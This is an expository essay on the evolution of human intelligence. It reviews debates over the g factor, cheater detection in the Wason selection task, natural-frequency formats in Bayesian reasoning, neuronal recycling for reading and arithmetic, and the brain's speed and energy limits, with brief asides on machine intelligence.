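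One objection to the cultural view is that learning from others depends on the learner's brain. A chimpanzee brought up in a human home does not learn algebra, so part of the difference between chimpanzees and humans must lie in the brain. Octopuses are hard to reconcile with the claim that social learning is what makes general intelligence worth the energy it uses. Most live alone, die young and never meet their parents, yet they have large brains for invertebrates, explore their surroundings and use tools.

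### Why the g factor is not a mechanism

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from g, a factor that summarises the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. It typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores. Kanazawa treats g as a mechanism in each person's head. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, argue that this is a logical mistake that more data could not correct.

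An invented example shows why. Four cars each have separate brakes, engine and suspension. Each owner splits their maintenance spending evenly across the three systems. Every £10 they spend adds a point to each system's score, and luck adds or subtracts one point.

| Car | Maintenance | Braking, acceleration, cornering | Scores if every owner spends £250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 11, 11, 11 | 26, 26, 26 |
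| B | £200 | 21, 19, 19 | 26, 24, 24 |
| C | £300 | 29, 31, 29 | 24, 26, 24 |
| D | £400 | 39, 39, 41 | 24, 24, 26 |

When owners spend unequal amounts, cars that brake well also accelerate and corner well. The correlations are all above 0.99, which produces one strong general factor, but no part of the car corresponds to it. If every owner spends £250, the correlations fall to exactly zero and the factor disappears, even though the cars still have all their parts and the average score is still 25. The factor described differences between the cars that came from their owners' budgets.

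Borsboom and Dolan use birth weight in the same way. Differences in birth weight may affect health, athletic ability and survival. If nobody could weigh babies, researchers could still infer those differences from the pattern of later outcomes, but they would be wrong to conclude that birth weight was an organ.

Nobody could discover g by studying one person, because it exists only as a dimension on which people differ. A doctor, by contrast, can find a heart by examining a single person, and it would be there even if all hearts were equally good. Because g isn't a part that each person has, the usual kind of adaptive explanation, which says what job a part did for our ancestors, doesn't apply to it. Borsboom and Dolan conclude that Kanazawa's theory cannot be both true and about g.

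Kanazawa replied in 2010 that adaptations do vary between people, since walking on two legs is a human adaptation and people differ in how fast they run. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues answered in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggests* that running speed also depends on the heart, the lungs and the will to train, so it doesn't measure any one adaptation. Similarly, they note, people with equal g scores seem to use their brains differently to reach them. They add that novelty isn't a coherent adaptive problem, since Kanazawa defines it only as whatever our ancestors did not meet. According to Penke's department, 29 more researchers had signed the comment before the journal insisted on a shorter list of authors. They included David Buss and Steven Pinker, prominent defenders of evolutionary psychology, so some of the criticism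 came from within that field.

The correlations could also arise without any general mechanism. Each test may draw on a large sample of small mental processes, so that any two tests share some of them. Or separate abilities may help each other as a child grows, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn arithmetic.

This shows that the g factor can't establish that people have a general ability to reason, not that they lack one. Chiappe and MacDonald also appeal to g, but their argument from changing climates and resourceful ravens doesn't depend on it.

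### Mutation and the differences between people

The differences that g describes still need an explanation. Selection for intelligence should have removed most of its heritable variation, but twin and family studies attribute 50 to 80 per cent of the variation in the populations studied to genetic differences.

One explanation is a balance between mutation and selection. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review, puts the number of new mutations at about 70 per person. Thousands of genes affect the brain, so some of these mutations are likely to harm it slightly. Suppose that each child is born with one new harmful mutation, and that each one a person carries reduces their number of offspring by 1 per cent. Selection then removes about one in a hundred of these mutations each generation. If people carry 50 on average, selection removes half a mutation per person while mutation adds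 one, so the average rises. At 100, the gain and the loss are equal and the average stops changing. Individuals still vary around it by chance, mostly between 80 and 120, and selection never eliminates this variation.

This could also explain the g factor. A mutation that affects cells throughout the brain would lower many abilities at once. In a commentary published with the article by Burkart and colleagues, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch predict that most animal species will show a g factor for this reason, including any with entirely modular minds.

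The genetic evidence is mixed. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants is not associated with childhood or late-life cognitive ability* reports that people with more rare protein-altering variants did not score lower. Penke had earlier proposed mutation-selection balance as an explanation, but in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, Penke and Jokela (2015) suggested that intelligence might be buffered against mutations.

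Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018) then found better support for mutation-selection balance in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*. Standard genetic tests miss most rare variants, but relatives share long stretches of DNA that include them, so the researchers studied about 20,000 people in Scotland, most of whom had family members in the sample. Common variants accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in g, and further genetic effects detected within families accounted for about another 31 per cent. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so the balance would produce a large contribution from rare variants. But the method can't show whether the variants it detects are harmful.

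Borsboom and Dolan mention another possibility, from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. If intelligence, strength and facial symmetry all reflect a person's general genetic condition, any of them can help others choose a healthy mate. Selection might then favour the correlations between these traits. Borsboom and Dolan don't endorse this idea, but it is at least the right kind of explanation, because it is about differences between people.

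### General intelligence in other animals

Mice have a g factor too. Mice that quickly learn their way around a maze also tend to be quick at telling odours apart and avoiding a shock. In the studies that Burkart and colleagues review, a single factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in performance. This factor doesn't simply reflect how fearful or fit the mice are, and mice that score high on it are also better at working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item means.

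In the most useful of these experiments, on 29 mice, researchers trained working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The training improved the animals' general scores, largely by improving their attention. This is better evidence for a shared process than any correlation, because the researchers changed one ability and the others changed with it. Results from similar training in people are disputed.

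Species differ in a similar way. Among 62 primate species, those that invent new behaviour more often also tend to use tools, learn from each other and deceive each other more often. One factor, which Burkart and colleagues call G, explains 65 per cent of this variation and correlates with brain size. They argue that separate modules would not produce this pattern, since each species would have the modules its way of life required. However, the data are counts of published observations, and how often scientists report a behaviour is only a rough guide to how well a species can do it.

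The results for great apes conflict. One study of 106 chimpanzees found separate factors for spatial and other tasks, while another that gave 99 chimpanzees a similar set of tests found a single, heritable factor. The first study found no single factor in human children either, so its tests or statistics may have been unable to detect one.

The newest evidence comes from Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*. They gave six tasks to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, in ten sessions over a year and a half. Most differences between individuals were stable, so the tasks measured something more lasting than an ape's mood that day. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, results on most of the non-social tasks were correlated, but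 results on the social tasks were not correlated even with each other. For example, apes that were better at following a person's gaze were not generally better at understanding a person's signals.

This could fit a general ability for physical problems alongside several narrower social skills. It doesn't fit a single factor behind everything or a single module for all dealings with others. With 48 animals and six tasks, though, it is too early to say how the ape mind is organized, and Bohn points out that nobody has yet designed tests specifically for apes.

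Burkart and colleagues conclude that mammals have both general intelligence and specialised modules. This is plausible, but the correlations support it less than Burkart and colleagues think. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, and that we can infer nothing from it about how minds work or evolved. This applies Borsboom and Dolan's point to animals. In another commentary, Ruben Arslan and colleagues note that no study with adequate methods has yet failed to find a g factor. Until such a study finds none in a less social species, we can't tell whether social learning has anything to do with g. Experiments that train one ability, or that set an animal a problem unlike any in its past, avoid these difficulties. Their results are evidence for some general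 ability in mice and ravens, which would be much older than humans.

### Copying human intelligence in a machine

If Cosmides and Tooby are right, an engineer who wanted to copy human intelligence would have to reproduce many mechanisms, each with its own built-in knowledge. Progress would come one domain at a time, and a single general learner would have too many possibilities to search. But their argument is about an animal with one short life. A machine can train on far more experience than any animal gets, so a general learner might succeed in a machine even if it would have failed in our ancestors. That success would not show that the human mind is a general learner.

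Chiappe and MacDonald's account suggests that the engineer would have less to copy, only working memory, analogy and a few kinds of learning. The engineer would also need to supply goals, because without them the machine could not tell a solution from a failure. On Kanazawa's theory, someone could copy only the mechanism for handling novelty, which would produce a machine that was good at new problems but very bad at recognising faces.

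The relations Koenigshofer describes are features of the world, not of the brain. A machine might therefore learn them from any sufficiently rich experience, or its designers might build them in, and neither method would require copying anything human.

On the cultural view, a perfect copy of a human brain that grew up alone would be less capable than a normal adult, because it would have missed what people learn from teachers or books. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they acquire much of this knowledge without a human brain or a childhood. If Heyes is right that people also learn ways of thinking from one another, a model might pick up some of those from the text along with the facts.

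Engineers could not copy g, because it is not a component of any person. If researchers gave a set of tests to many different machines, they might well find a general factor in the scores. But that factor could simply reflect how much each developer had spent on training, as it could reflect maintenance budgets in the case of the four cars.

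## How do evolved ways of thinking fare on modern problems?

If natural selection shaped how people think, it should affect which problems they find easy or hard. A common explanation of poor reasoning, called mismatch, is that people do badly on a modern problem because the mind evolved to solve different ones. Psychologists have applied this idea to a four-card logic puzzle and to the interpretation of medical tests. Reading and arithmetic are also modern, yet most people who go to school learn them.

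### The four-card puzzle

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle now called the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, G, 7 and 8. The task is to pick the cards you need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other.

The answer is A and 8. Only an A paired with a number other than 7 would break the rule, and either of these cards could turn out to be such a pair. The 7 doesn't matter, because other letters are allowed to have a 7 too. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, put the usual success rate at about 10 per cent. Most people choose A and 7, or just A.

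Now suppose the cards stand for four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking cola, one is 16 and one is 24, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18. The logic is the same as before, but most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

People also do badly with familiar rules that only describe something, such as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice". This counts against psychologists' first explanation, that familiar, concrete content made the difference. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed an evolutionary explanation instead. Exchanging favours with non-relatives can't evolve if some of them take favours and return nothing, because those who help them will leave fewer descendants. She therefore expected selection to have produced a domain-specific mechanism for detecting cheaters, people who take a benefit without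 meeting the requirement attached to it.

She tested this with a rule her participants could not have met before, that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a prized food reserved for tattooed men. In another, tattooed men lived in a different place from other men and might have been eating whatever grew there. Of 24 Harvard students, 75 per cent chose the right cards when the story presented the rule as an exchange, but only 21 per cent did when it presented the rule as a description. The same students did about as well on an abstract rule (25 per cent) as on the descriptive one, and only somewhat better on a familiar rule about transport (46 per cent).

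Cosmides then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." By logic, you should now check the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava, but to catch a cheater, you should still check the man who is eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. In two experiments with reversed rules, 67 and 75 per cent of the students made the cheater-catching choice, and only one out of 48 made the logical one.

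This result was impressive because Cosmides predicted an answer that people almost never give to other versions of the puzzle. It rules out the idea that social rules simply make people more logical. But the students may have needed only an ordinary understanding of the story. Anyone who has read that cassava is reserved for tattooed men will take the reversed rule to mean the same thing and look for untattooed men eating cassava.

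### Relevance or cheater detection?

Sperber and colleagues think that comprehension explains people's choices in all versions of the puzzle. On their account, people unconsciously work out the point of stating the rule and pick the cards that bear on that point, rather than working through the rule's logic. "If there is an A, there is a 7" seems to be about cards with an A and a 7, so people turn over the A and the 7. But sometimes the point of a rule is to deny something. "If it's real champagne, it's expensive" means there is no cheap champagne, so you would check the champagne and the cheap bottles, which is the correct choice.

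If this is right, the puzzle should be easy even in a story with no cheating, as long as the forbidden combination is easy to think of and worth knowing about. In one experiment, the prince of an imaginary country boasts that its free market has solved every economic problem and says that anyone of working age has a job. Readers take him to be denying that there is unemployment, and 70 per cent chose the right cards. In a version where he says instead that anyone over 65 is without a job, only 25 per cent did, though the cards and nearly all of the story were the same.

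Another experiment used only letters and numbers. Some participants read that a machine had been printing the wrong letter on some cards, and that the man who repaired it said it now worked. When participants had this story and the wrong combination was easy to picture, 57 per cent solved the puzzle, compared with 5 per cent of those who had neither aid. Each group had only 21 people, but the difference is large. Nobody in the story was taking a benefit they hadn't earned.

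A specialised mechanism could still exist alongside this general one. Cosmides and her colleagues argue that the specialised mechanism takes over when a problem involves exchange. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, reply that people have to understand the problem before any other mechanism can work on it, and that understanding it already points them to certain cards. They conclude that nobody has yet tested Cosmides's hypothesis, because the selection task is unsuitable for testing it. They cite an experiment with the rule that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent of participants looked for travellers who might have broken it. When it had lapsed, 15 per cent did, and 71 per cent looked for travellers who might have obeyed it anyway. But Cosmides could also accept this result,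 since nobody can cheat on a rule that no longer applies.

The best evidence for cheater detection comes from experiments that keep the rule the same and change people's motives. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, used a rule that only children who live in a certain town may attend its excellent school. Participants had to check the work of volunteers who assigned children to schools. The share of participants who chose the right cards was 68 per cent when the volunteers were mothers who might have cheated for their own children, 45 per cent when they were angry and wanted to embarrass their supervisor, and 27 per cent when they were absent-minded old ladies who might have made mistakes.

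In a larger experiment, Cosmides and colleagues varied whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, stood to benefit from breaking it and could easily do so. When all three conditions were present, 64 per cent of participants succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when two were present and 26 per cent when one or none was. The rule meant the same thing throughout, and breaking it would always have cost the town money. Cosmides and colleagues argue that a mechanism for finding cheaters would produce this pattern, but that a general concern with broken rules or lost money would not.

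The stories may also have told people what to look for, though. A mother who cheats will get an outsider into the good school, which is the combination the rule forbids. An absent-minded volunteer might also send a local child to the bad school by mistake, so it is less obvious which cards to check. Cosmides and colleagues point out that people readily notice accidental violations of safety rules, such as working with toxic gas without a mask. They think a separate mechanism deals with danger. But working without a mask is dangerous whether or not it is deliberate, so the relevance account can explain this too.

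There is more promising evidence for an evolved cheater detector outside the puzzle. Cosmides and colleagues cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while leaving reasoning about precautions intact, which would be surprising if both depended on exactly the same process. They also report that children detect cheaters at three or four, and that hunter-horticulturalists in the Ecuadorian Amazon do so about as well as students. Schooling is therefore unlikely to explain the skill, but children might still learn it, since they grow up everywhere with rules, favours and quarrels about fairness. Language models, which have no evolved cheater detector, have also done better on realistic versions of the puzzle than on abstract ones, though they may have picked this up from human writing.

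### Does the g factor matter for evolved problems?

Kanazawa's theory predicts that people with high scores on the g factor will do better on evolutionarily new problems but not on old ones. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) tested this in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, with 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. The students saw one card at a time and had four seconds to decide whether to turn it over to check a rule. Some rules were arbitrary, such as one that diet soda must be in a purple container. Others were precautions, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water, or exchanges, such as washing a motorcycle in return for borrowing it.

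As Cosmides would expect, students did better on precautions and exchanges than on arbitrary rules. But general intelligence (g) predicted accuracy on all three types of problem, with correlations of 0.25 for arbitrary rules, 0.36 for precautions and 0.44 for exchanges. This order is the reverse of what Kanazawa's theory implies. Kaufman and colleagues do not think g matters more for exchanges, because their exchange problems measured differences between students more consistently, which alone would raise the correlation.

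The result is a problem for Kanazawa's theory but not necessarily for Cosmides's, because a student has to understand the story before any cheater detector can help, and g may predict how well students do that. The scores for precautions and exchanges were also closely correlated (0.63, or 0.90 after correcting for measurement error), but as with the four cars, this doesn't prove that one mechanism handles both.

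Students with higher g were not faster at reaching correct answers. In a blog post about the study, *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, Kaufman (2011) suggests that specialised mechanisms make people quick while deliberate reasoning makes them accurate. Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird later analysed 228 experiments on the selection task and concluded that intuition leads people to choose cards that match the rule, while deliberation leads them to look for counterexamples (reported in Khemlani, 2018, *50 years of the selection task*).

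Failing the abstract puzzle may not be a serious fault. Suppose the A and the 8 each have an even chance of breaking the rule. Someone who turns over only the A will be wrong only if the A follows the rule and the 8 breaks it, which happens ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time. Sperber and colleagues, who make this calculation, say that being right three times out of four is not good enough but is far from hopeless. Outside the laboratory, you would also test whether all ravens are black by looking at ravens rather than at everything that isn't black.

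### Percentages and counts

Mistakes about medical tests can matter much more. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of women who don't have cancer. The problem is to find the probability that a woman who tests positive has the disease. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

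(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 0.078

So the probability is about 8 per cent. People often give an answer close to 80 per cent, because they overlook how rare the disease is. The problem is easier if you imagine 1,000 women and count them:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

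Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, which is again about 8 per cent. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage compared the two formats on 15 problems of this kind. Participants solved 16 per cent of the problems when given percentages and 46 per cent when given counts.

The proposed explanation is that the mind evolved when people learned about risks one event at a time. Someone who remembered how often a certain kind of cloud had brought rain was keeping a rough count, and did not need to know separately how common rain was, because the count already reflected it. Percentages and probability theory are only a few centuries old. On this view, the mind is good at judging probabilities when the information comes as counts of events.

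Later research confirmed the benefit, but the success rates were lower. McDowell and Jacobs tried to reconcile twenty years of studies in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016). Their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, combined 226 estimates from 35 articles and found an average success rate of 4 per cent with percentages and 24 per cent with counts. About three quarters of people therefore still fail with the format that is supposed to suit them. Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and colleagues investigated these failures in a paper in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019). They found that many people who received counts turned them back into percentages and then got stuck.

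The main rival explanation, which doesn't involve evolution, is that counts make it clear which groups are nested in which. The 8 women with cancer and a positive test are part of the 103 with a positive test, so dividing 8 by 103 gives the answer. Percentages obscure this, because 80 per cent and 9.6 per cent are shares of two groups of very different sizes. Counts can obscure it too. If the test is positive for 80 out of 100 women with cancer and for 96 out of 1,000 women without it, you still have to allow for how rare cancer is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage agree that counts like these don't help, because nobody would arrive at them by simply tallying cases. So the two explanations make similar predictions about which formats work.

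They differ on cases where the groups are clear but there is nothing to count. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez (2001) described a single patient as having a certain number of "chances" out of 100 of being ill, and divided up those chances as one would divide up a crowd. People did about as well with chances as with counts, even though our ancestors did not tally chances.

The explanations also differ about who should benefit. If selection made counts easy to process automatically, success should not depend much on how well someone reasons analytically. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer tested this in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* and found that differences in cognitive processing did predict how well people solved the problems. This fits the idea that people have to work out how the groups are nested, though an evolved sensitivity to counts may still help them begin.

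People sometimes reason better with probabilities than with counts. In an experiment in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, participants did better when asked for a probability than when asked for a count if the information and the question were about samples of different sizes. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so it can be carried over from one situation to another, which is presumably why people invented it.

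Nobody disputes that clear counts help, but the structure of the problem explains the evidence at least as well as ancestral experience does. A format that requires fewer steps would also be easier for a mind with a quite different history.

### Old circuits for reading and arithmetic

Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a brain region for reading. Yet skilled readers have such a region, and it is in roughly the same place in each of them. It lies on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, and responds to written words whether people read English, Hebrew or Chinese. Damage there can leave someone unable to read but still able to speak, see and even write.

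The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains our ability to read by what he calls neuronal recycling. Learning to read repurposes a circuit that evolved for a similar task, recognising objects by their shapes. The circuit can change only so much, and this limits which scripts people can learn easily. By Gould and Vrba's definition this reuse is an exaptation, though each reader has to make the change again by learning.

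One piece of evidence is that the circuit still shows traces of its earlier use. An animal has to recognise a predator whichever way it faces, so treating mirror images as the same object is useful. This habit causes trouble in reading, where b and d are different letters. Children learning to read and write often confuse the two, and some write whole words backwards, though nobody taught them to. Dehaene argues that they have to unlearn the habit, which the circuit already had before they started reading.

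Writing also seems to have adapted to the brain. Mark Changizi and colleagues (2006) counted how often lines meet in an L, a T, an X and other shapes in about a hundred writing systems. The junctions that were common in writing were also common in natural scenes, where they mark the edges and corners of objects. Scribes probably settled on shapes that people found easy to recognise.

Dehaene and colleagues (2010) tested the theory more directly by scanning 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Some could not read, some had learned as adults, and the rest had learned as children. The better people read, the more strongly the region responded to words. It also responded slightly less to faces, as if the two were competing for space. But Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) found no such reduction when they compared readers and non-readers in northern India. There is good evidence that reading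 uses an older visual region, but less evidence that learning to read makes vision worse.

The same region becomes active when blind people read Braille by touch, so its original function can't have been purely visual. Its connections to the rest of the brain may matter more. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The pattern of connections at five predicted where each child's word region would later appear. The region may be suited to reading because it links the recognition of shapes to language.

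Dehaene gives a similar account of arithmetic. Infants and many animals can tell roughly how many things they see, and single cells in monkeys' brains respond most strongly to particular numbers of dots. In people, a fold in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, is active both when they estimate quantities and when they calculate. The Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon have number words only up to about five. Pierre Pica, Dehaene and colleagues (2004) found that they could compare and add large groups of dots approximately, about as well as French participants, but did much worse than the French at exact subtraction, even with small numbers. The rough sense of quantity therefore seems to be widely shared, while exact arithmetic depends on number words or some other way of counting.

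The parietal region also helps to direct attention and eye movements. André Knops and colleagues (2009) trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether people were moving their eyes left or right. When they gave the program recordings of the same people doing arithmetic, it tended to classify addition as a movement to the right, as though people were moving along a number line. But overlapping activity doesn't prove that the same cells are involved in both tasks, and because the region is active in so many tasks, its activity is only weak evidence about the history of any one of them.

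### What a mismatch explanation has to show

The newness of a task isn't enough to explain why people do badly at it. Our ancestors had neither letters nor percentages, yet most people learn to read fluently. Anyone who explains a failure by evolutionary mismatch must say what the old conditions were, how the new ones differ, and why that difference causes the failure. They should also have evidence about the past that doesn't come from the failure itself.

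Good evidence would show that performance improves because the old conditions have returned, not just because the problem has become simpler. The evolutionary case for counts is weak on this point, because counts may well be older than percentages but they also require less arithmetic. A better test would compare two formats that require the same number of steps, only one of which resembles what our ancestors encountered.

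To avoid inventing explanations afterwards, Cosmides works out from evolutionary theory what a mechanism should do and then tests for it, rather than finding a mechanism first and speculating about its purpose. She did this with the reversed cassava rule, where she predicted a strange answer and got it. But a successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that other theories would not have led to it.

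Mismatch explanations are easy to invent. People do badly on the abstract card puzzle, so one can say that our ancestors never had to reason about letters and numbers. If people had done well, one could have said that hunters were always testing rules, such as whether a certain track meant a certain animal. Both stories sound reasonable, but neither requires any evidence about the past, and an explanation that would have worked equally well for the opposite result doesn't explain the actual one.

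Accounts of the ancestral past are also easy to adjust to suit an argument. Cosmides writes that our species spent over 99 per cent of its history as hunter-gatherers, so our minds should be adapted to that life and not to the industrial world. This may be true of complex mechanisms, which take a long time to evolve. But hunter-gatherers lived in forests, deserts and Arctic cold, and the people who appeal to their way of life don't agree about what it was like. Kanazawa describes it as so stable that new problems were rare, while Chiappe and MacDonald argue that constant change made people intelligent.

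Evolved design is therefore a better guide to what people will need help with than to what they will fail at. Nearly all children learn to speak without lessons, but they need years of teaching to read. Dehaene's account also predicts some of their particular difficulties with reading, such as confusing b and d, but it doesn't predict that these will last.

### Teaching, notation and tools

Our World in Data estimates that about one adult in eight could read two centuries ago, while nearly nine in ten can today. Human genes can't have changed enough in that time to explain this, so schools must have made the difference. Even the abstract card puzzle becomes easier with practice. When Wason and Johnson-Laird let people make a series of choices and told them the result of each, nearly everyone began by choosing cards that matched the rule. They soon realized that they needed the possible counterexamples,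 and then everyone chose all of those cards.

Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught some people to solve problems like the one about cancer screening by putting percentages into Bayes' theorem, and others by turning the percentages into counts. Both groups could apply their training to new problems, but the group taught to use counts improved more at first and kept the skill longer. A better notation can therefore make teaching more effective, whether counts help because our ancestors used them or because they are simple.

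Tools can help people reason without any teaching. In the experiments in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people who could move cards around while working on a problem did better, with probabilities as well as counts. Handling the cards seems to have helped them think. Neither having all the groups laid out on the cards nor greater interest in the task was enough to explain the improvement. Similarly, a person with a pencil and Arabic numerals can multiply two four-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do in their head.

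These repairs have limits. Feedback works in the card puzzle because people can see at once whether they were right, but a doctor may not learn for years whether a patient had cancer. Learning to turn percentages into counts helps only people who notice when a problem calls for it. Most patients therefore depend more on how the hospital writes its leaflets than on their own reasoning, and even with a well-written leaflet, many will get the answer wrong unless the leaflet includes it.

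## What limits human thinking, and would the same limits bind a machine?

People can hold only a few digits in mind at once, which is why a pencil helps them multiply large numbers. The brain's energy use, the speed of its signals, the way babies are born and the human lifespan also limit thought. Some of these limits would apply to any thinking machine, while others apply only to a brain made of living cells.

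### Energy, size and speed

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. It runs on about 20 watts (Wang, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, 2026), or roughly 410 kilocalories a day. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together account for 70 per cent of the energy a resting body uses (Bostrom and Sandberg, *The Wisdom of Nature*, 2008). An ancestor with a larger brain therefore had to find more food or spend less energy on something else. The burden is heaviest at the start of life, because the brain accounts for 60 per cent of a newborn's energy use and the mother has to supply that energy.

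Birth limits the size of the human brain. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. Babies could be born with smaller heads and grow more afterwards, but they would be helpless for longer, which Bostrom and Sandberg point out was much more dangerous for our ancestors than it is today.

Nerve signals are also slow. The fastest fibres carry them at about 100 metres per second, and many fibres in the brain are far slower. Even in the fastest fibres, a signal would take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross the 15 centimetres of a human brain. In that time, a signal in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres. So a much larger brain would have trouble coordinating its parts, while a computer can fill a building and still send signals from end to end faster than a brain can.

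A neuron in the cortex typically fires only a few times a second, while the switches on a computer chip can change state billions of times a second. Brains partly make up for this with tens of billions of neurons working at the same time.

### Working memory

The psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold seven items in working memory, give or take two. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human limits that engineers might copy in machines, cites this estimate along with several other bottlenecks. For example, when two signals in quick succession each require a response, people are slow to respond to the second.

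Human working memory holds a limited number of items, but each item can contain a lot. Someone who knows European history can remember 106614921945 as three dates instead of twelve digits. Practice therefore lets people keep more in mind without increasing the number of items. A computer's working memory is also limited, but its owners can add more.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) combined many such bottlenecks into one estimate, that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, proceeds at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

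Take a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, that is ten characters a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry almost 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and the average character carries only about 1 bit. The rate is therefore:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

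Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Small differences in how hard they hit the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In one record solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second for looking and remembering alone. Zheng and Meister did no new experiments but collected figures like these from existing studies and competitions:

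| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The highest rate is ten times the lowest, so "10 bits" is a rough order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister don't think this matters much, because the difference they want to explain is far larger. Each of the 6 million cone cells in a human eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion bits per second for the whole eye. That is about 100 million times the rate at which people act.

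The two numbers measure different things, which makes the gap between them less puzzling. The larger is the most that the cones could transmit, and the smaller counts only what people do with the information. Any device that draws simple conclusions from large amounts of data will show a similar gap. A traffic camera that counts cars, for example, may take in millions of bits a second and output less than one.

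The information rate of someone's behaviour is also a poor measure of how much thinking they do. A mathematician who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true produces a one-bit answer. A computer that reached the same answer in a day would also have a tiny rate by this measure, however many calculations it performed.

It is more puzzling that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time. At a party, you can follow any of the conversations you hear, but only one at a time. A lack of neurons is unlikely to be the reason. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic model of a simple decision-making circuit that uses only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex.

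One tentative explanation for why people follow only one train of thought at a time is evolutionary. The first nervous systems probably helped animals steer towards food and away from predators. An animal is in one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it had no need to follow several paths at once. If human thought reuses this machinery to move among ideas instead of places, it may have inherited the same limit. People who compete at memorising cards often imagine placing them along a familiar route, which fits the idea that abstract thought borrows from navigation.

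On this account, abstract thinking reuses abilities that evolved for movement, and people can follow only one train of thought because animals can take only one path at a time. But an animal could still benefit from comparing ten paths at once before choosing one. The trick of memorizing items by imagining them along a route might also work simply because people remember places well. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that nobody knows what in the brain limits people to one train of thought.

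### Does the figure leave out most of what the brain does?

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He told The New York Times (2024) that counting them would make the rate vastly higher, though he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* called *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts*, cites the reply as an example of opposition to Zheng and Meister's claim, but accepts that the brain takes in information much faster than it acts on it.

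A hypothetical example shows how much the objection could matter. Suppose staying upright requires adjusting 50 muscles five times a second, each to one of four levels. A choice among four levels is worth 2 bits, so if the adjustments were independent, the total would be 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 bits per second. Muscles work in groups, so the real number would be lower, but even 50 bits per second would be five times Zheng and Meister's figure.

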